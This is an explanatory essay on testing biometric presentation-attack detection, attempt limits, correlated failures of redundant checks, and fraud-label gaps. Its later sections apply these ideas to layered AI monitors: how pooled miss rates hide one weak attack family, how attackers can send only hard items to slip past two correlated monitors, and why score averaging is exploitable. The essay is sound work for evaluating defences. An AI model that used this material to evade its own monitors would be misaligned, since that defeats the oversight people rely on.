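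The guidelines set a separate target for deliberate attacks. A test should show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts made with a fake. The FMR limit is 1 in 10,000, so the acceptance limit for fakes is about 700 times the limit for strangers using their own fingers.

### Two rates for each attack species

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric sensor, for instance with a mask, a printed photograph or an artificial fingerprint. Many systems have an attack detector, which tries to tell such attacks from genuine presentations before or alongside the comparison with the stored template. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing these detectors, defines one rate for the detector and another for the whole system:

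- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector takes for genuine presentations.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks of one species that the whole system accepts.

A species is a class of attacks made with the same production method. Artificial fingers cast in the same way from the same silicone belong to one species, even if they copy different people's fingerprints.

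A fake normally has to both get past the detector and match the victim's template, so IAPAR tends to be lower than APCER. Products can also rank differently on the two rates. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) tested complete systems from companies and universities on artificial fingerprints. On one set of fakes, one entry's detector missed 28.4% but its whole system accepted 1.4%, while another entry's detector missed 8.2% and its whole system accepted 4.8%.

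A system can also achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting almost everyone. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entry accepted only 0.22% of fakes but failed to match 99.7% of genuine fingers. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that exposes this, which *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) defines as the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate (FRR) at the same threshold. If each failed match counts as a false reject, that entry scores 99.9%, while another entry that accepted 16.5% of fakes scores 35.6%.

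ISO/IEC tells evaluators to rate each species separately and gives an example to show why. Two systems face the same ten species. The first catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second catches 85% of the attacks from every species. Anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat the first system every time, so despite its higher average, it is the better system only if something prevents attackers from using that species.

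### Grading attacks by difficulty

A custom silicone mask is harder to obtain than a printed photograph. Busch mentions a custom mask from 2018 that cost more than $3,000. A phone that stops the photograph but not the mask may still be good enough for most people, so evaluators grade attacks by attack potential, an idea from the Common Criteria security scheme. It measures an attacker's capability, taking into account knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Under the ISO/IEC standard, evaluators who want a single figure report the rate for the most successful species at a given attack potential.

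The FIDO Alliance starts from a framework with six factors: time, expertise, equipment, access to the victim's characteristics, knowledge of the product and access to the product. It drops the last two because anyone can buy the same phone and study it. The other four determine an attack's level:

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Victim's characteristics | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
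| A | Under a day | Layperson | Standard | Easy to get, such as a photo from social media | Printed fingerprint, face photo on a phone screen |
| B | Under a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Harder, such as a video or stolen fingerprint image | Gelatin or silicone finger, paper mask |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or custom-built | Difficult, such as a 3D record of the finger | 3D-printed finger, silicone mask |

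An attack's level is the highest it reaches on any one factor. Levels also change as knowledge spreads. Deepfakes that animate a single photograph with a cheap, readily available tool now count as Level A.

The original framework scores each attack twice, once for the work of discovering it and once for the work of carrying it out. The FIDO Alliance combines the two scores, which makes the levels simpler but loses the distinction between them. For example, an expert may need a month to find a recipe that a layperson can follow in an afternoon. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass an AI model's safeguards, are an extreme case, because someone who finds one on a forum can copy it in seconds.

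### Inside a FIDO test

A FIDO laboratory tests products against six Level A species and eight Level B species, and leaves out Level C. It tailors four of the Level B species to the product's technology. It makes one fake of each species for each of 15 enrolled people, or 210 fakes in all. It first checks that the fakes are good enough copies, for instance by trying them on another system that has no detector. It then presents each fake in 10 transactions, for a total of 150 transactions per species and 2,100 overall.

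For login products, the IAPAR limit for each species is 15% at Levels 1 and 1+, which allows 22 acceptances in 150 transactions, and 7% at Levels 2 and 2+, which allows 10. Products that compare a selfie with an identity document must meet the 7% limit for each species and a 4% limit across all species, which allows 84 acceptances in 2,100 transactions.

Suppose one of these face products never accepts 13 of the species but accepts the fourteenth 20% of the time. That is 30 acceptances in 150 transactions for that species, and 30 in 2,100 overall. The pooled rate of 1.4% is within the 4% limit, but the product fails because the rate for one species exceeds 7%. It should fail, since an attacker who knows about that species will use only that one.

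The pooled limit catches a different weakness, one spread across all the species. If the product accepts 9 of 150 fakes from every species, each species' 6% rate is within its limit, but the total of 126 acceptances exceeds the pooled limit.

Testing the first product on 14 more species that it never accepts would halve its pooled rate to 0.7% without making it any safer. Attack families are the equivalent of species for an AI monitor, and a single miss rate pooled across several families can likewise hide a high miss rate on one of them.

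### What a pass leaves open

The FIDO Alliance's test for fakes is statistically weaker than its test for zero-effort impostors. The impostor test requires the upper confidence bound to be below the limit, while the test for fakes compares only the observed rate with the limit. Even if all 150 transactions were independent, 10 acceptances would leave an upper bound of about 9% at 80% confidence, above the 7% limit. The stricter rule would allow only seven acceptances.

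The transactions aren't independent, either, because the laboratory presents each fake ten times. Suppose a product always accepts one person's artificial finger and never accepts the other 14. It passes, with 10 acceptances in 150 transactions. Even if a species produces no acceptances, the laboratory has tested fakes of only 15 people, so at 80% confidence the attack could still work on up to about 10% of the population.

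The number of species can also be misleading. Under the FIDO definition, photographs from two models of printer are two species, as are photographs shown on two models of phone. Six Level A species could therefore be slight variations on one idea, though the Alliance must approve the laboratory's choice of species. Readers need the list of species as well as the number.

Vendors also receive the recipes, procedures and materials well before the test. This has some advantages, since the Alliance wants different laboratories to use roughly equivalent species, and ISO/IEC warns that their error rates may differ anyway. But a pass then mainly shows how a product handles fakes its maker had time to prepare for.

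### The 2025 Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 Rally also had a track for attack detection. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack, the hardest of which involved specialised or costly methods. Six of the systems were active, meaning they asked the user to do something, such as turn their head. The other 12 were passive and only analysed the images.

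The organisers measured APCER and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine presentations that a detector takes for attacks. The results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* come to:

| Result | Active systems (of 6) | Passive systems (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the APCER threshold | 3 | 1 |
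| Met the BPCER threshold | 2 | 8 |

Most passive systems reliably let genuine users through but were poor at stopping fakes. A stricter threshold might have helped some of them, but it would also have rejected more genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine presentations, above the 5% allowed.

Paravision's was the only passive system that met the APCER threshold. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected less than 0.5% of genuine presentations. Paravision says that passive detection is no longer the weaker approach. That seems fair for its own product, but the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times as high, roughly 14%. Neither Paravision nor Biometric Update gives results by attack species, so readers can't tell whether a few attacks of every kind succeeded or one kind succeeded often.

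### Materials the detector has never seen

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) has run since 2009. Its organisers normally give entrants images of real and artificial fingers to train their detectors on, and then test the detectors on other images. In the early editions, the fakes in both sets came from much the same materials, so a detector could do well by learning what gelatin looks like. The organisers added some unfamiliar materials to the 2015 test and have used only unfamiliar ones in the tests from 2017 to 2021. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) gives the average error rates of the three best entries in each edition:

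| Edition | Fakes missed (APCER) | Genuine fingers rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 2011 | 27.0% | 23.5% |
| 2013 | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | 27.0% | 1.1% |

By 2019, detectors seemed to cope quite well with new materials. Most fakes had come from volunteers who pressed a finger into something soft to make a mould. The 2021 edition introduced a new method called ScreenSpoof, in which the organisers photographed fingerprints left on a phone screen, cleaned up the images with software and printed them on transparent sheets to use as moulds. This attack is more realistic because the victim doesn't have to cooperate.

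ScreenSpoof explains only part of the increase. The three best entries still missed an average of 17.1% of the fakes made with the volunteers' cooperation. One possible reason, according to the review, is that the training set, unlike those of other years, contained no glue-like materials.

The new method affected individual detectors very differently. These are some of the APCERs that Casula and colleagues report:

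| Entry and scanner | Ordinary fakes | ScreenSpoof fakes |
|---|---|---|
| JLWLivDetW, Green Bit scanner | 8.2% | 54.4% |
| LivDet21DanC1, Green Bit scanner | 25.4% | 3.3% |
| LivDet21DanC1, Dermalog scanner | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| LivDet21CanC1, Dermalog scanner | 0.2% | 59.1% |

The last row is the most worrying. The ordinary test included 8,200 comparisons with fakes, and the detector missed about 15. If those comparisons had been independent, the upper bound on its APCER would have been about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Its APCER on the new fakes was about 200 times that, even though they were made of the same materials as the ordinary ones and differed only in how the mould was made.

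The problem remained four years later, in the 2025 edition. A detector from the company JIIOV missed about 7% of ordinary fakes on each of the two scanners, but 46% of ScreenSpoof fakes on one and 49% on the other. Orrù and colleagues provided no training data this time, so entrants chose their own. This tests how well developers prepare for unknown attacks, but the organisers could no longer guarantee that the materials were unfamiliar. For example, JIIOV had trained its detector on several earlier LivDet datasets, and the 2025 test included latex, which those editions had used.

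### Why known species can't bound a new one

A confidence bound applies to the population the tester sampled. With 150 silicone fingers, a tester can estimate how often silicone fingers made the same way will succeed. Testing more of them makes the estimate more precise but provides no information about a material that nobody has tried.

Testing more species has limited benefit. ISO/IEC notes that age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all affect a fake fingerprint, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species from existing materials. A proper statistical test of them would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't carry over to a new material.

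Suppose a laboratory could somehow draw 14 species at random from all possible ones, and the product stopped every attack from each. At 95% confidence, up to 19% of all species could still defeat it. Even that bound would be of limited use, because attackers look for species that work rather than choosing at random, and they need only one.

The measured error rate also depends on the skill of the person making the fakes. ISO/IEC says that a rate above zero proves only that a species of fake can succeed, since another tester might do better or worse with it. It suggests assuming that attackers always use the best possible fakes. That assumption gives a minimum detection rate with fewer presentations, but only for the species tested, because an untested one could do better.

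### How many tries an attacker gets

IAPAR gives the chance of success in one transaction. FIDO laboratories turn off limits on the number of tries during testing, so an attacker's overall chance has to take account of the limits in the finished product. If tries are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives:

| Attack | Chance per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
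| Stranger's own finger, FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Fake at an IAPAR of 7% | 7% | 30% | 52% | 97% |
| Fake at an IAPAR of 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Allowing fifty tries is therefore reasonable against strangers but far too lenient against someone with a decent fake. The FIDO Alliance limits face verification to five transactions. Temoshok and colleagues set limits of five consecutive failures before delays begin and 50 before a shutdown. Both limits double if the system has attack detection that meets the 7% target. Each delay must last at least 30 seconds.

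A system with a detector for fakes can reasonably allow more tries because each one is supposed to be less likely to succeed. Without a detector, five tries with a fake that works at least 13.5% of the time give an attacker at least as good a chance as ten tries at 7%. The higher overall limit is harder to justify. An attacker with a hundred tries at 7% has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and the minimum delays add only 45 minutes.

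The limits also apply to consecutive failures, and the guidelines recommend that a successful login reset the count. Someone who shares a home with the victim could make four tries every night, and the victim's login each morning would reset the count. The attacker would get 120 tries in a month without triggering a delay.

All the percentages in the table assume independent tries, so a real attacker's chance of success could be lower or higher. Suppose an IAPAR of 7% means that 7% of fakes always work and the rest never do. Someone with one fake then has a 7% chance of success, whether they try once or ten times. But an attacker may learn from failure and press more lightly, moisten the fake or cast a new one from another material. For someone who improves with each try, the 52% estimate for ten tries could be much too low.

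### Master fingerprints

Attempt limits usually apply to one account or device, so they give little protection against a fake that matches many people. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), Philip Bontrager and colleagues trained a neural network to generate realistic images of partial fingerprints, then searched for images that matched as many people as possible. At a threshold with an FMR of 0.1%, one image could match more than a fifth of the people in their test.

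Such an image is an artificial "wolf", the term for a person who easily matches others. A test with ordinary volunteers is very unlikely to include one, because making one takes a deliberate search for the matcher's weak points. If a thief had five stolen phones and a master print that works on a fifth of people, trying it once on each phone would give a 67% chance of opening at least one. None of the phones would impose a delay, because one failed try is too few to trigger it.

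A stricter threshold greatly reduces the success rate. At an FMR of 0.01%, the rate in the study was only about 1%, though that is still about 100 times the nominal rate. The study compared digital images directly with stored fingerprints, whereas a thief would have to turn the image into a physical fake and get it past the attack detector, or find a way to bypass the sensor.

### Attacks that bypass the sensor

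In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds data into the system behind it, for example with software that imitates a phone's camera and supplies a deepfake video. The attacker doesn't hold a mask or screen up to a real camera, so a detector that looks for mask edges or screen glare may find nothing wrong.

APCER and IAPAR don't cover these attacks, because the ISO/IEC standard deals only with what happens at the capture device. A product could therefore have an excellent IAPAR and still accept every injected video.

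One defence is to make the response hard to prepare in advance. The system can shine random colours on the user's face or ask for an unexpected phrase, though a fast enough deepfake tool could respond to either. Another defence is to check that the data came from a genuine sensor. Temoshok and colleagues recommend verifying the sensor and the device, for instance through cryptographically signed information about them. They also recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device where possible, because a central system creates more opportunity for large-scale attacks.

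Testing for injection attacks is less advanced than testing for physical fakes. For face verification, the FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. The Alliance says later versions of the requirements may include penetration testing. The European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection attack detection, in 2024. ISO/IEC began work on an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456.

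Injection attacks should be easier to test than physical fakes in one respect, because software can inject thousands of videos overnight, while a laboratory has to make fakes by hand and press them onto a sensor. Attackers can automate injection too, and they can control every pixel, much as a user controls every character of a message to an AI model. Attacks on AI monitors are more like injection than like physical fakes, because they don't have to get past a sensor.

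An experiment in the 2025 LivDet competition gives some idea of how effective this control is. Orrù and colleagues assumed an attacker wouldn't know how the entrants' detectors worked, so they used their own detector as a stand-in when making small digital changes to images of fake fingerprints. On fakes of one material, the changes raised the share that JIIOV's detector missed from 31% to 78%. Another entry's miss rate fell from 27% to 1%, apparently because its detector worked too differently from the stand-in for the changes to fool it. The organisers describe their attacks as relatively naive and expect more sophisticated ones to do considerably more damage.

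## When two checks fail together

In the LivDet experiment, the digital changes that got more fake fingerprints past one detector made them easier for another to catch. A system that ran both detectors and rejected whatever either one caught would have missed at most 1% of those fakes. That makes combining checks attractive, but two checks can fail together far more often than multiplying their error rates suggests. For two checks that each fail 1% of the time, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of only 0.01%.

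### Every check or any check

Some systems accept a claim only if every check passes, such as a banking app that asks for both a fingerprint and a PIN. Others accept it if any check passes, such as a phone with several enrolled fingers. Suppose an impostor gets past the first check with probability p₁ and past the second with probability p₂. If the two results are independent, the false accept rates (FARs) are:

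Every check must pass: FAR = p₁ × p₂

Any check is enough: FAR = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two independent checks each have a 1% false accept rate (FAR), an impostor has a 0.01% chance of passing both and a 1.99% chance of passing at least one. The FIDO Alliance extends the second calculation to B enrolled fingers, which gives 1 − (1 − FAR)^B, where FAR is the rate for a single finger.

The second rule is safe to use even if the results are not independent, because an impostor's chance of matching at least one of B fingers is never more than B × FAR. For small rates, the formula gives almost exactly that value.

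Multiplying the false accept rates of two checks can underestimate how often an impostor passes both. If each rate is 1%, the product is 0.01%, but the true combined rate could be anything from 0, if the checks never fail on the same impostor, to 1%, if they always do. The product could therefore be up to 100 times too low.

### What a little correlation does

The joint rate is the share of cases in which both checks fail. If r is the correlation between their failures, then

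Joint rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the covariance of the two failures. With two 1% checks and r = 0.1, the joint rate is 0.01% + 0.099%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the product. The error is worse for better checks:

| Failure rate of each check | Product | Joint rate at r = 0.01 | Joint rate at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
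| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.0101% |

In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint rate about 100 times the product. When failures are this rare, the joint rate is roughly r times the rate of a single check, so cutting both checks' failure rates tenfold cuts the joint rate only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold.

A low r can also mislead when one check is much better than the other. If the checks fail 1% and 10% of the time, r can't exceed about 0.3. At that value, the weaker check fails every time the better one does, so adding the weaker check achieves nothing.

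### Why separately built checks fail together

The best explanation of this correlation comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says its cost long confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. Its supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

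Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that separate work is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, a system meets many different inputs, and the joint rate is the average over all of them:

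Average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is again the product rule. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

The same argument applies to any pair of checks. Suppose 5% of cases are hard, and each check fails on 20% of the hard cases and none of the others. Each check then fails on 1% of all cases, but both fail on 5% × 20% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is twenty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Here r is 0.19, although neither check influences the other. If the first check fails, the case must be hard, so the second has a 20% chance of failing too. A third check of the same kind would reduce the joint rate to 0.04%. It would catch 80% of what the first two missed, rather than the 99%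 that its overall failure rate would suggest.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, between two difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. Suppose 5% of cases are hard for each check, and each check fails on 20% of its hard cases and never on the rest. If the two sets of hard cases don't overlap, the checks never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of each set overlaps and the checks fail independently within the overlap, the joint rate is 0.1%, still ten times the product of their individual failure rates.

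Using different methods is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't justify multiplying the rates. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Estimating θ directly would take many separately written versions, which a normal project doesn't have. They concluded that engineers must measure the dependence.

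### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

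Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. One Californian version failed 97 times, and a Virginian version failed on 94 of those same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.2. Another pair failed together 15 times, compared with an expected 11. The four failure rates alone would not have shown which pair was the better combination.

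Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. But Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that versions with seemingly unrelated faults also failed on the same inputs. We would expect this from the difficulty argument.

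Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics argued that the experiment used casual methods, too little testing and too small a problem, and that a more rigorous UCLA study had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had also used students, and had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on. It used a development method close to UCLA's, ran 921,000 test cases, and also found that failures weren't independent.

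This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result seems a strong answer to the complaint about methods. The complaint about scale is fairer, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson themselves said their result might not extend to other programs.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. On average, a majority vote of three versions failed on 0.004% of tests, about 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

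### Faking one trait out of two

In these experiments the inputs were random, but an attacker can choose which check to attack. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) tested a multimodal biometric system, which combines several traits, in this case a face and a fingerprint. They found that the FAR rose dramatically when the attacker faked either one alone. This is evidence against the common claim that an attacker would have to fake all the traits.

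An attacker can sometimes fool a system that checks both face and fingerprint by faking only one of them. Many such systems add up or otherwise combine the matchers' scores, so a high score on one trait makes up for a low score on the other. Suppose genuine users score about 80 on each trait, strangers score about 20, and the system accepts any total of at least 100. An attacker with a perfect copy of the victim's face scores 80 for the face and 20 for their own finger, which adds up to 100, so the system lets them in.

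A separate threshold for each trait would prevent this, but an attacker who can fake one trait would still have only one check left to beat. If a stranger has an independent 1% chance of passing each check, the false accept rate is 0.01% for ordinary strangers and 1% for someone with a perfect fake of one trait. A tester who measures only ordinary strangers won't see that hundredfold increase.

Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, proposed a method for testing what happens when an attacker fakes some traits but not others. They applied it to face, iris and fingerprint scores. Three traits give six such combinations, three with one fake and three with two. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* proposed combining scores in ways that also account for how secure each trait is.

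Some early studies made no fakes and assumed that a fake would score exactly like the genuine trait, as in the example above. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested actual fake faces and fingerprints in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. They confirmed that faking one trait can defeat a combined system, but found that assuming perfect fakes can be too pessimistic. If the fake face in the example scores 50 instead of 80, the attacker's total is 70 and the system rejects the attempt.

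Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, turned this into a way to estimate the risk from fakes that nobody has made yet. They model a fake's score as αG + (1 − α)I, where G is a genuine user's score, I is a stranger's score, and α varies randomly between 0 and 1. The fake scores like a stranger if α is always 0 and like the genuine user if α is always 1. A tester can vary the distribution of α to see how the FAR changes as fakes improve. They report that the method reliably predicted the effect of attacks they hadn't used to build it.

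This gives a more realistic estimate than assuming perfect fakes. Designing for perfect fakes also makes the system stricter, so it rejects more genuine users. But attackers keep improving their fakes, so it still makes sense to report the result at α = 1 as a worst case.

### One theft, two factors

A single event can also defeat two checks that use different technologies. Suppose a bank lets a customer in if they have the right phone and know its six-digit passcode. A thief who picks up a lost phone and gets ten guesses at a random passcode has 1 chance in 100,000, but one who watches the owner type the passcode and then steals the phone gets in every time. If one phone theft in 100 happens this way, about 1% of thefts succeed, roughly 1,000 times the rate for guessing.

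A fingerprint sensor may not keep out someone who knows the passcode, because the phone accepts either check. The FIDO Alliance notes that a device may allow five biometric transactions and then switch to a PIN or password, so that person can fail five times and then type in the passcode.

Hardware engineers have the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They add that hardware designers search systematically for such common causes and change their designs to remove them. For authentication, that would mean listing what each check relies on and looking for anything that more than one check shares.

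### Testing the combined decision

The simplest way to avoid these calculations is to measure how often the whole system fails. For login products that combine biometrics, the FIDO Alliance calculates FAR and the false reject rate (FRR) from the final decision. If the product collects every trait before deciding, each volunteer provides all of them. If it asks for a second trait only when needed, the laboratory designs the test around that sequence. If users can choose which trait to give first, the laboratory may assign the order at random. The same requirements apply if the product also uses a PIN or the user's location.

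This method doesn't require an estimate of r, because the measured rate already includes the effect of any dependence between the checks. The Alliance also holds combined products to the same limits as single ones, so a vendor gets no credit for a second check unless it improves the result. It has a separate procedure for testing combined products with fakes.

The drawback is that testing the checks together takes many more trials. If two checks that each fail 1 time in 1,000 were independent, their joint failure rate would be 1 in a million. By the Rule of 3, supporting that rate would take about 3 million error-free trials, compared with 3,000 for either check alone. A combined test will therefore often support a much weaker claim than the product rule, but the product rule's claim would rest on an untested assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental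 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low.

### Layered AI monitors

An AI developer might check the same conversations with a small classifier and a language model. How their misses combine depends on how the developer connects them. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of harmful conversations:

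| Arrangement | A harmful conversation gets through if | Miss rate if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor can block | Both miss it | 0.25% | 0% to 5% |
| Both must flag it to block | Either misses it | 9.75% | 5% to 10% |

In some systems, a cheap monitor reads everything and an expensive one makes the final decision on whatever the cheap one flags. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the system misses at least as much as the cheap monitor would alone. In other systems, either monitor can block a conversation by itself. The second monitor can then catch what the first misses, but a false alarm from either is enough to block a harmless conversation. A developer who says only that a system has two layers of monitoring hasn't said whether the second layer reduces misses or adds to them.

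Averaging the two monitors' scores creates the same weakness as adding face and fingerprint scores. An attacker who gets a very low score from one monitor may escape detection even if the other gives a high score.

When either monitor can block, the benefit of having two depends on how much their misses overlap. Two monitors may miss the same things because they share training examples, a base model or a written definition of harm. If the software cuts off long conversations before passing them on, neither monitor receives the text after the cut.

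*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that language models make similar mistakes. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so substantially more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. Accurate models may agree more partly because they tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

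*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity is a problem when one model oversees another. In one comparison, Google's Gemma 2 27B judged 38 models from six developers, with a sample of about 8,700 for each.

These findings are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't provide a joint miss rate. The main measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It wouldn't work for monitors that only flag or don't flag, because two monitors that both miss a harmful item always agree. An alternative measure in the same paper, agreement when either model is wrong, would work better. In the earlier example, where each check fails on 1% of cases and both fail on 0.2%, it comes to 0.2/1.8, or about 11%.

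A developer choosing a second monitor should look at how many of the first monitor's misses it catches. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 1% of harmful items, and 0.2% of harmful items get past both. Monitor C misses 5% of harmful items overall, and the same share of the items that A misses. A and C together miss 0.05%, a quarter as many as A and B, even though C is much worse than B on its own. The comparison is fair only if B and C add about the same number of false alarms.

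Language models also make it easier to measure difficulty, which was impractical for software engineers in the 1980s. A developer can run twenty monitors, built from different models and prompts, on the same harmful items and count how many miss each one. If most of the monitors miss the same few items, adding another similar monitor probably won't help much.

Attackers can raise the joint miss rate by sending only hard items. Suppose 5% of harmful items are hard, and each monitor independently misses 20% of those and none of the rest. Both monitors then miss 0.2% of all harmful items but 4% of the hard ones. An attacker who sends only hard items has about an even chance of getting at least one past both monitors in 17 independent tries. Joint miss rates, like single miss rates, therefore need to be reported separately for each attack family.

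### The figures a developer would need to publish

Two separate miss rates of 1% tell a reader only that the joint rate is somewhere between 0 and 1%. To narrow that down, the developer would have to run both monitors on the same harmful items, at the thresholds used in deployment, and publish all four counts. For 10,000 items, the earlier example would give:

| | Second monitor flags | Second monitor misses |
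|---|---|---|
| First monitor flags | 9,820 | 80 |
| First monitor misses | 80 | 20 |

The joint miss rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If the items are independent, the upper bound is about 0.29% at 95% confidence. Readers would also need to know how many separate scenarios the items came from. The same kind of table for harmless items would give the combined false alarm rate.

Three monitors would require eight counts, and a breakdown by attack family would multiply that number. A simpler option would be to publish a file with one row per item, giving its attack family, its scenario and each monitor's score. Readers could then calculate the joint rate for any combination of monitors and thresholds. The file wouldn't need to include the text of the attacks, although a developer might still worry that attackers could use the scores to learn which families work best.

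The labels must not come from the monitors. Knight and Leveson note that some earlier experiments treated two programs as correct whenever they agreed, and so could not reliably detect errors that both made. A developer has the same problem if its reviewers look only at items on which two monitors disagree, because the reviewers never see the items that both missed.

The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever either monitor changed. Suppose retraining cuts the number of items that only the first monitor misses from 80 to 30, and does the same for the second. Each monitor's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the product of the two rates falls to a quarter of what it was. But both monitors still miss the same 20 items, so just as many harmful items get through as before.

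## How fraud teams estimate the fraud they missed

A laboratory chooses which fakes to present, so it can count the ones that get through. A bank must judge live payments without knowing which are fraudulent. It learns about some of its mistakes late and never learns about others.

### Late, missing and hidden outcomes

Fraud teams learn of most missed card fraud when a cardholder disputes a strange charge. The card company then takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat says a dispute may arrive a week or two months after the payment. Stripe therefore left the most recent 60 days out of its models' training and test data.

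Some victims never notice the fraud. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that a fraud system treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a certain number of days, so it records unreported fraud as genuine.

Both problems make the miss rate look too low. Suppose a system catches 2,000 frauds and misses 300, a miss rate of 13%. If victims eventually report 200 of the 300, the bank will calculate a miss rate of 200/2,200, or 9%. After only a month, when half of those reports have arrived, it will calculate 100/2,100, or less than 5%. The latest month therefore tends to look best, even if nothing has improved.

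Blocking a payment hides its outcome, because a cardholder can't dispute a charge that never went through. The bank doesn't know how many of its blocks stopped fraud and how many only annoyed a customer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which cases have known outcomes.

### Learning from alerts

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how these gaps affect a classifier. They used more than 75 million online card payments by European cardholders, in two sets with fraud rates of 0.19% and 0.24%. The larger set averages about 185,000 payments and 440 frauds a day. The system they modelled has investigators who can check only 100 cards a day. The investigators phone the cardholders and label the recent payments on each card, so those labels arrive quickly. In the main experiment, all other labels arrived a week late.

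The researchers trained classifiers on different combinations of labels. These are the results on the larger set, where precision is the share of alerts that were fraud and AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks all payments:

| Training data | Precision of alerts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled | 61% | 0.91 |
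| Both, in separate classifiers with averaged scores | 77% | 0.94 |
| All of the past week's payments, labelled at once | 63% | 0.96 |

The last row is an ideal that no bank could achieve. Separate classifiers gave the most precise alerts, probably because in a pooled set the many delayed labels outweigh the investigators' few recent ones.

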